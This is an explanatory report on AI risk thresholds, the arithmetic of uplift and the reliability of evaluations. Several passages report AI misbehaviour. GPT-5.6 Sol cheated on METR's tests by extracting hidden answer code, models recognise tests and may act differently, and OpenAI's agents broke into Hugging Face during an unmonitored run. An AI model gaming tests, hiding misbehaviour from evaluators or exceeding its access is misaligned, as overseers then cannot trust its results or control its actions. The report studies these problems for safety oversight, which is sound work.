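The British nuclear industry uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public per year of a plant's operation. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks in between, many industries follow a rule called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires an operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

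These limits are less scientific than they look. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied a figure from another industry or country, and few worked out systematically how much risk the benefits would justify. AI regulators would therefore have many precedents to choose from and little reason to prefer any one.

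A limit also depends on how much it covers. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. Similarly, if a society tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from all AI models and ten developers contribute equally, each developer may contribute only about 1 in 10,000.

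Aviation can work with such small probabilities because engineers have decades of records on how often parts fail and what happens when they do. For AI there are few relevant incidents, nobody understands well why models fail, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and smaller harms. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents provide some of this data, but nobody can tell from them how often such an incident would become a catastrophe.

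### From a tolerable risk to a permitted uplift

Suppose 100 people a year try to carry out a biological attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI.

yearly risk without AI = 100 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000

Suppose also that society will accept at most the same amount of added risk from AI. Each attacker's chance of success can then double, so the capability threshold is a twofold uplift. With 1,000 attackers, the risk without AI is already 1 in 100, so an extra 1 in 1,000 allows only a 1.1-fold uplift.

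permitted uplift = 1 + (extra risk society accepts ÷ risk without AI)

| Attackers per year | Yearly risk without AI | Permitted uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 11-fold |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2-fold |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.1-fold |

Probably nobody knows the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold error in their chance of success would change the answer just as much. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found an uplift of about 1.4 on a typical task. If the same figure held for a whole attack, mid-2025 models would be well within the limit with 100 attackers, but with 1,000 they would add about four times as much risk as society accepts.

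The calculation is still useful because it shows which missing information matters most. A larger trial might narrow the uplift to between 1.2 and 1.7, but the permitted uplift could be anything from 1.1 to 11, so that wouldn't settle whether the models are over the limit. A better estimate of the number of attackers might settle it.

It also shows why Koessler and colleagues want limits on the absolute increase in risk. As they point out, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A rule that always permits a twofold uplift would allow an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 if there were 100 attackers, but 1 in 100 if there were 1,000 attackers.

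AI may also change how many people try, which the formula leaves out. If a model doubles both the number of attackers and each attacker's chance of success, the risk is four times as high.

### Leaving room for error

A safety margin is the gap between the level that would be dangerous and the lower level at which a developer must act. Suppose an uplift of 2 would be dangerous, tests may understate uplift by a factor of 1.25, and better tools could raise it by another factor of 1.2 after release. A measured uplift of 1.33 could then mean a real uplift of 2 (1.33 × 1.25 × 1.2 ≈ 2), so the threshold should be 1.33.

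An early-warning level is set lower still, to give the developer time to prepare. If measured uplift rises by 0.1 every three months and the safeguards take six months to build, work on them has to start at about 1.13 for them to be ready by 1.33. No affordable trial could distinguish 1.13 from 1.33, so the developer would have to use a cheaper test for the early warning, such as a set of written questions.

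The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin. The margin should cover improvements in a model after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit such margins when they apply their thresholds.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also includes adequate margins among its main recommendations. It advises developers and governments to compare a model with an appropriate base case, distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk, and weigh an outcome's likelihood against its severity. It favors setting "good, not perfect" thresholds soon and erring on the side of safety where data are lacking. That is reasonable when the harm may be irreversible, but the attacker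 example shows that the same uplift can count as a minimal or a substantial increase, depending on the base case.

Raman and colleagues include more kinds of harm than most company policies do. Their November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After workshops with outside experts, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, which can build up gradually as institutions adopt AI. With this broader scope, a harm isn't ignored merely because no test of a model would reveal it. But it is also much harder to measure all the harms on a common scale, since there is no agreed way to weigh discrimination against deaths.

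### Models that put numbers on the risk

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several numerical thresholds for hacking that AI companies have set or proposed. Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, and Meta's framework mentions flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. OpenAI proposed a threshold at which a model more than doubles people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but later dropped it for unknown reasons. These figures are easier to check than "meaningful" help, but they still describe capabilities rather than how many attacks would follow. If attacks become ten times cheaper, a gang that is short of money may launch many more, while one that struggles to collect ransoms may launch hardly any more.

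Risk models are meant to fill that gap. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as tracing how a hazard leads to harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Nuclear engineers have long done both, working backwards from an accident to its possible causes and forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes.

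*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts this approach to AI. Researchers choose a few representative scenarios, break each into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then estimate how a model with a given score on a relevant test would change each step, and combine the steps into an overall risk estimate. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), does this for cyberattacks, using scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the study covers nine risk models.

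An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 20 small companies a year with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One attack in ten succeeds, and each success does $200,000 of damage.

yearly damage = 50 × 20 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $20 million

Suppose AI lets each group make 1.5 times as many attacks and multiplies the success rate by 1.4 and the damage per success by 1.1. Yearly damage rises about 2.3-fold (1.5 × 1.4 × 1.1), to about $46 million. A developer that looked for a doubling in each of the three separately would not flag this increase.

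Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, experts give a range for each one. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes to build this spread into a threshold for biological weapons. A model would exceed the threshold if, for example, the simulated uplift in an attacker's chance of success was more than twofold at the 90th percentile, meaning that more than one simulated case in ten was worse than a doubling. A model could exceed this threshold even if its central estimate was well below twofold. The laboratory trial's estimate was 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If an estimate for a whole attack had that range, its 90th percentile would be about 2.1 (assuming that the logarithm of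 the uplift follows a bell curve), just above the threshold. More precise research could bring that figure below the threshold, so a developer would have a reason to fund it. The drawback is that the rule limits relative uplift, so it allows much more extra risk when there are many attackers.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also concludes that the larger obstacle in biology is now a lack of estimates for the attack stages that stop most people, along with disagreement about which stages an attacker can avoid. Wording is a smaller problem because the lower thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already mean much the same thing. If an attack has five necessary stages, an uplift of only 1.15 times at each one doubles the chance of success (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). Uplift at a stage matters much less if the attacker can pay someone else to do it.

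Ziosi and colleagues consider AI risk modelling to be at an early stage. Cyberattacks are a good place to start because they happen constantly and leave records to check estimates against, whereas loss of control has no such history. The cyber study also uses language models for some of its estimates and compares them with people's estimates. This could make it easier to update a risk model for each new AI model, but errors shared by several language models would be hard to notice. For now, risk models are probably most useful for finding out which inputs matter most, since a precise total can give a false impression of how much anyone knows.

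### When every model passes and the total still rises

Marginal risk is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes company frameworks as especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This fits Englander's advice, because marginal risk is what a decision to release a model would change. If a terrorist can already download an equally helpful model, withholding a new one does little good and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk.

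A measurement of marginal risk depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two. The first is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. The second is a world that includes the most dangerous models already available, so it changes whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

In the example with 100 attackers, society allows AI to add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk. Suppose each new model adds 0.3 in 1,000 compared with the best rival model. Every developer can truthfully report that its model is well within the limit, but after ten releases AI has added 3 in 1,000, three times the limit. Measured against a fixed baseline, the fourth model would have exceeded it. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can also reduce its marginal risk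 by releasing smaller improvements more often, without slowing its overall progress.

Comparison with rivals can also weaken safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took rivals' models into account. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.) A company with such a policy might lower its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's policy allowed this only if the company rigorously confirmed the rival's position, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change publicly, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

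Those conditions answer part of the criticism, but a company may not be able to meet them. It would have to judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside, when it has trouble judging its own. Even if the rival's model is more helpful to an attacker, the company's model could still add risk, because the attacker may not know which is more helpful, may find the rival's harder to use, or may get further by combining the two. A second risky model also adds to the danger of loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent.

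*marginal risk is bs* warns that ten companies that each add 1 percent a month would together add 10 percent, but it admits that such sums can overstate the marginal risk, because a second AI system makes no difference if the first would already have killed everyone. One reader of the post imagines developers who each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, with only a 10 percent chance overall that such an AI can be made safe by then. The chance of doom is 86.4 percent with two developers and 89.3 percent with three. Because the third developer adds less than three percentage points, it could defend its decision on marginal grounds, even though nobody would call the situation acceptable.

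Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where the dust from any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

Marginal risk is therefore a good guide to what one company's release will change, but not to whether the total risk is tolerable. Somebody has to measure the total against a fixed baseline, and no single developer is responsible for doing that.

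### Who may set the level?

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work on such thresholds too. Companies have since done most of the work of developing them. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides how often a catastrophic accident is acceptable.

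Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is tolerable. That decision requires judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be when little is certain. Companies already make these judgements every time they release a model, although they profit from the release and most of the people exposed to the risk have no say.

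Another, more practical reason is that neither developers nor intelligence services can work out the permitted uplift in the conversion above alone. A developer can measure uplift, but intelligence services are more likely to know how many people are trying to build a weapon and how close they get. A government could set the tolerable risk and share a rough range for the number of attackers, and companies could derive capability thresholds from these.

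Regulators would still need enough expertise to check the companies' estimates, and perhaps to make their own. Asking different assessors about different stages of an attack would make it harder for any one of them to steer the final figure toward a convenient result. Raman and colleagues would also involve a wider range of people in setting the thresholds. Even a well-run national process has a gap, because an epidemic that begins with an American model could kill people in countries that never accepted the risk.

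### What delay costs

Safeguards take money and effort, and they can delay a useful model. Suppose a safeguard would delay a release by three months but reduce the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, saving 100 lives a year on average. If the model would help doctors save 200 lives a year, the delay would lead to 50 deaths, and the safeguard would make up for them in six months. If the model would save 2,000 lives a year, the delay would lead to 500 deaths, and the safeguard would have to work for five years to make up for them. Few models stay in use that long, but the developer may be able to reuse the safeguard in later ones. If a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime, the delay would lead to fewer deaths but also prevent fewer.

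The benefits are at least as hard to estimate as the risks. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much economic benefit should outweigh one death, and measured that benefit by companies' revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because a scientific breakthrough may be worth far more to society than to the company whose model made it possible.

One option is to accept a higher risk when safeguards are expensive. Another is to set two limits. No loss from delay would justify a release above the upper limit. Between the two, the developer would have to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the losses from reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics call ALARP vague and say it can stifle innovation, and people would certainly argue about whether 500 lives lost to a delay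 are grossly disproportionate to 100 saved each year. But the developer would have to make that case with figures others could check, and would have less room to exaggerate the benefits of its model.

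## Can the tests be trusted?

A threshold is only as reliable as the measurements people compare with it. Weather services can check their forecasts against the weather, but nobody can check the warning signs of an AI catastrophe against real cases, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

People can still check an indicator by asking whether the test resembles the task that would do the harm, whether different tests of the same ability agree, and whether earlier results predicted later events.

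### Three checks

Many tests don't closely resemble the real task. In biology, o3 outscored most virologists on written questions, but novices who could use it did little better in a laboratory than those who couldn't. For AI research, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and concludes that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. One reason for the difference is that test designers prefer tasks a computer can mark, which tend to be tidier than real work.

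METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they kept improving exponentially at some other tasks.

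Different tests sometimes give similar results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a person would need for the longest tasks that OpenAI's Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and UK AISI got 30 minutes using only mathematics tasks. But Astra solved almost everything in the first set of tasks, so the true figure could be from eight minutes to an hour.

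Measures of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research differ even more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week METR investigation. Benchmark scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right, since someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week deciding what to try. But the staff figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

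Past readings have a mixed record as predictions. In February and March, METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small operations without permission, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But on 26 June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour by its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and called this a reassuring sign that the company would also catch more dangerous tendencies. The attack began about two weeks later, and OpenAI took eight days to notice it. METR meant tendencies such as systematic power-seeking, not break-ins, but the attack came from an evaluation that ran without such monitoring, so the monitoring's success elsewhere in the company was poor evidence about that evaluation.

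Some forecasts were too low. The team that tested Astra had predicted that models might pass seven minutes without written reasoning by 2028, and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra has almost certainly passed the lower figure and may have passed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

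### How much should a good result reassure anyone?

A test for a dangerous ability clears a model if the model does badly on it. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the test would clear 20 of the 100 dangerous ones and 810 of the 900 safe ones.

chance that a cleared model is dangerous = 20 / (20 + 810) ≈ 2.4%

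If the test catches only 40 percent of dangerous models, it misses 60.

60 / (60 + 810) ≈ 6.9%

In this invented example, the better test cuts the risk by about three quarters, and the worse one cuts it by less than a third. But the better test raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so a developer whose model sets it off can say that the alarm is probably false.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If it is as good as the better test and its errors are independent, only 0.5 percent of the models that both tests clear are dangerous. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 2.4 percent. Agreement between tests is therefore much more valuable when different people built them in different ways.

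The 80 percent is the hardest number to measure, because doing so requires a set of models known to be dangerous. Researchers could instead train a harmless ability into some models, hide it, and count how often testers find it. But a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged in training.

### Tests that are too short

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. It may finish them in minutes, and it can't necessarily do every two-hour job.

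The measure becomes unreliable once a model can do nearly all the tasks. With the tasks METR used in mid-2026, this happened at around 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was especially hard to measure because METR also detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how one counts cheating attempts.

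| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

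METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its usual method counts breaking into the marking system as a failure, which makes sense for judging whether a model can complete tasks legitimately. But breaking in also shows a skill relevant to hacking, so counting it as a failure could make the model look safer than it is.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own main test contributed little to it.

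The choice of tasks matters even below the ceiling. In January, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new software for running them. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth in time horizons from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold.

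Equal steps on the scale are not equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the doubling time can stay steady even when the rate at which models improve changes a lot.

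METR's November update includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, which should raise the highest level of capability the tests can measure. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by the same team (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a program marks each answer. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had faulty marking that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only 84 percent.

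OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could make their scores too high. The other fault could make scores too low, and nobody can tell from a score which had the larger effect. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software developers remove bad problems from the original SWE-bench, so even a set that people have checked can have serious faults.

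Marking that rejects correct answers does more harm in a test for dangerous abilities than in other tests. It makes the model look less capable than it is, and the developer may conclude that the model doesn't need stronger safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. In 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation it was in and showed considerable awareness of its situation.

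Recognising a test does no harm unless the model then acts differently. Suppose the better test would catch 80 percent of dangerous models, but one in four of those recognises it and behaves well. The test then catches only 60 percent, and the chance that a model it clears is dangerous rises from 2.4 to 4.7 percent.

This makes a fall in misbehaviour hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A sceptic can fairly object that if both more and less misbehaviour are reasons to worry, no result could show that a model is safe.

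METR says a test before release can't settle the matter, and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems. That access would let them check how the company trained the model. For example, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. A drop in observed misbehaviour is more reassuring if the developer hasn't rewarded the model for hiding it.

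### Testers who don't try hard enough

Testers can also miss an ability because they don't use the model well. Karnofsky writes that an evaluation should bring the model as close to the dangerous capability as it can get "if used effectively". That takes serious effort from experts, and a company in a hurry to release a model may not give them the time.

A test can greatly underestimate a model if it leaves out a simple addition. In the persuasion experiments, a tester who tried the small open model without its helper program would have missed a third of what it could do.

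Test results also depend on how much access outside testers get. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without the usual refusals, along with the model's full written reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. Without such help, an outside tester may measure the model's safeguards rather than its underlying ability.

### The hardest test anyone could run

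Limit evaluations could help with several of these problems, because they come as close as possible to the real harm. Karnofsky mentions a precedent from before AI, the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. The laboratory learned much more from this than it would have from a written exam, but the experiment took more than two years.

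The main objection to limit evaluations is their cost. The larger biology trial described earlier would need about 78,000 hours of supervised laboratory work. A developer that releases a model every few months can't run such a trial for every release, so it would have to rely mostly on the cheaper tests that Karnofsky wants people to base on the limit evaluation.

A cheap test of this kind should miss almost no dangerous models, even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose it catches 99 percent of dangerous models but clears only 60 percent of safe ones. If 10 percent of models are dangerous, as before, only about 0.2 percent of the models it clears are dangerous, but about 46 in every 100 models tested set off the alarm and need the expensive test.

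Doing well on a limit evaluation wouldn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the real world differs from any controlled test. Karnofsky argues that developers should still assume a strong possibility that it is dangerous and act accordingly, since no practical test remains that could show otherwise. This rule is sensible for abilities but helps less with tendencies, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could do so in a limit evaluation too.

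### What became of the canaries?

Some warning signs were proposed years ago, so we can see how they have worked out. In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a sceptic about AI risk, suggested four in MIT Technology Review. He called them "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces his article with a critic's replies.

| Etzioni's canary | State in late 2026 |
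|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | Partly here: models do a growing share of AI research, but people still set the priorities |
| Cars drive themselves as well as people do | Partly here: driverless taxis work in some cities, within set areas |
| AI does a doctor's job | Partly here: models are good at many written cases, but don't do the whole job |
| AI holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Here since about 2023 |

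Etzioni had asked Amazon's assistant Alexa what to do about a trophy that was too large for his carry-on bag, and it had no answer. Any popular chatbot can now answer that question. The ability to hold a conversation was a good sign of faster progress, since within about four years language models were writing much of the code at AI companies and breaking into other companies' computers.

Etzioni also predicted that when a canary collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide on red lines. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that this contradicts his own account, in which a canary's collapse shows that human-level AI is near. The critic compares waiting until then to funding epidemic control only after a local outbreak has started to spread.

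Several years after the conversation canary died, developers can usually switch off their own models but not other people's copies of open ones, and governments have not agreed on binding red lines for frontier models. Etzioni attached no response to any of his canaries, so nobody had to act when one died. He could reply that there is still time, because human-level AI has not clearly arrived. The critic was also at least partly wrong about the pace, having expected that AI would probably not formulate its own learning problems within ten years.

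A canary's appearance can be partly good news. One reader's notes, *new article from oren etzioni*, point out that people would have to solve limited versions of AI safety before they could put self-driving cars and AI doctors into general use. Those solutions might not work for much more capable systems, though.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic method. Experts list milestones leading to an event, such as AI that matches an average adult at economically relevant thinking, and draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. The canaries are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that every path to the event passes through.

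They tried this out using interviews with 25 experts about what held AI back, but drew the arrows themselves. They arrived at three canaries: breaking inputs into separate abstract parts that a system can recombine, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things the system can't see, such as someone's intentions.

It is hard to tell whether models have any of these abilities yet. Models now do advanced mathematics, which Cremer and Whittlestone thought would depend on the first one. Either models have acquired that ability or they didn't need it, and a test score can't show which. Flexible memory is probably still incomplete, because most models don't keep learning from experience after training. A sign that describes what happens inside a system is hard to use if people can't agree on when it has appeared.

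Their other example has held up better. They suggested that poor language skills might be preventing bots from manipulating voters, because people stopped talking once they noticed they were chatting with a machine. Models have since overcome this limitation, and in experiments they do change people's political views. But a campaign's main obstacle is now finding people willing to talk.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that they can only find out how accurate their method is by trying it and tracking its predictions. They prefer too many canaries to too few, because missing a real one could be much worse than wasting some money watching a useless one. They also warn that a canary may give little notice, and that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner.

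### Who does the testing?

A developer knows its own model best, but it also profits if the model gets a good result. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why an outside check matters. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

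The public statement was more reassuring than the evidence justified, though not clearly false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

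Outsiders could reach these conclusions only because Anthropic gave them access. METR interviewed staff and saw scores for unreleased models, but Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too, which would add to the danger. This reason is serious but also convenient, and the public can't tell how much of the missing material it applies to. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusions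 without publishing anything sensitive.

METR depends on the companies in other ways. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but uses access and computing credits that AI companies provide. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

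In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. McCandlish says METR's investigation was separate from this. Embedded evaluators could have the deep access that METR thinks is necessary, and they could follow a model through training instead of seeing it just before release. They would be more independent if the company could not remove them or withhold their conclusions, because an evaluator who can be removed and wants to stay has a reason to soften criticism.

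The European Commission itself pays for some outside expertise. The EU AI Act Newsletter described a €9.08 million tender in six parts, which cover risks including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. According to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'*, the Commission has hired METR, the testing company EquiStamp and Epoch AI to help its staff recognise when models might escape human control. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, under which a consortium led by FAR.AI will work on threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio belongs to the consortium and also has a contract with the American government to develop biological tests (SecureBio, 2026).

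These contractors work for a regulator that can fine companies, so they are in a stronger position than evaluators who test at a company's invitation. But the same few organisations advise several governments and companies, so their judgements may share mistakes. Not all of them are neutral about the danger, either. METR's head, Beth Barnes, has told the public "you should freak out", and a sceptic might trust the results more if someone who expected less danger had helped to design the tests.

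The funding is also modest. Split equally, the tender would provide about €1.5 million per part. The 78,000 hours for a single large biology trial would cost €3.9 million at an assumed €50 an hour.

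## What has happened when a threshold was reached?

Since May 2025, AI companies have announced several times that they were treating a model as having reached a threshold. Each time, they added safeguards and then released the model in some form. In every case below except the last, the company acted as a precaution and had not determined that the model had reached the threshold.

| Date | Model | Threshold | What the company concluded | What it did |
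|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction | It could not rule this out | Added safeguards and released the model |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | High, biology and chemistry | It would treat the model as High, as a precaution | Added safeguards and released the model |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | It would treat the model as High, as a precaution | Added safeguards and released the model |
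| August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | It could not rule this out | Paused some work and slowed the release |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | The model meets the threshold | Released the model, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted |

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and first used the third, ASL-3, with Opus 4. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's finding of "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". ASL-3 included better protection against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request.

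That spring, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed an early-warning level that Google had set below its actual threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the threshold within months, so it used the warning as intended and sped up its work on safeguards.

OpenAI also gave some notice in June 2025, when it announced that its models were approaching High in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It treated ChatGPT Agent as High a month later.

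A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity by removing the bottlenecks that limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. As an extra condition for this level, OpenAI had promised that models would have safeguards against their own misbehaviour, as well as against misuse, before it used them internally on a large scale.

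Five months after the first High model, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The models were presumably at the High level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI seems to have broken its own rule on large-scale internal use if a test with tens of thousands of agents counts as such use. Otherwise, the rule did not cover the test in which the break-in happened.

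### How Astra reached Critical

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI set the threshold there because such a model might let one person hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

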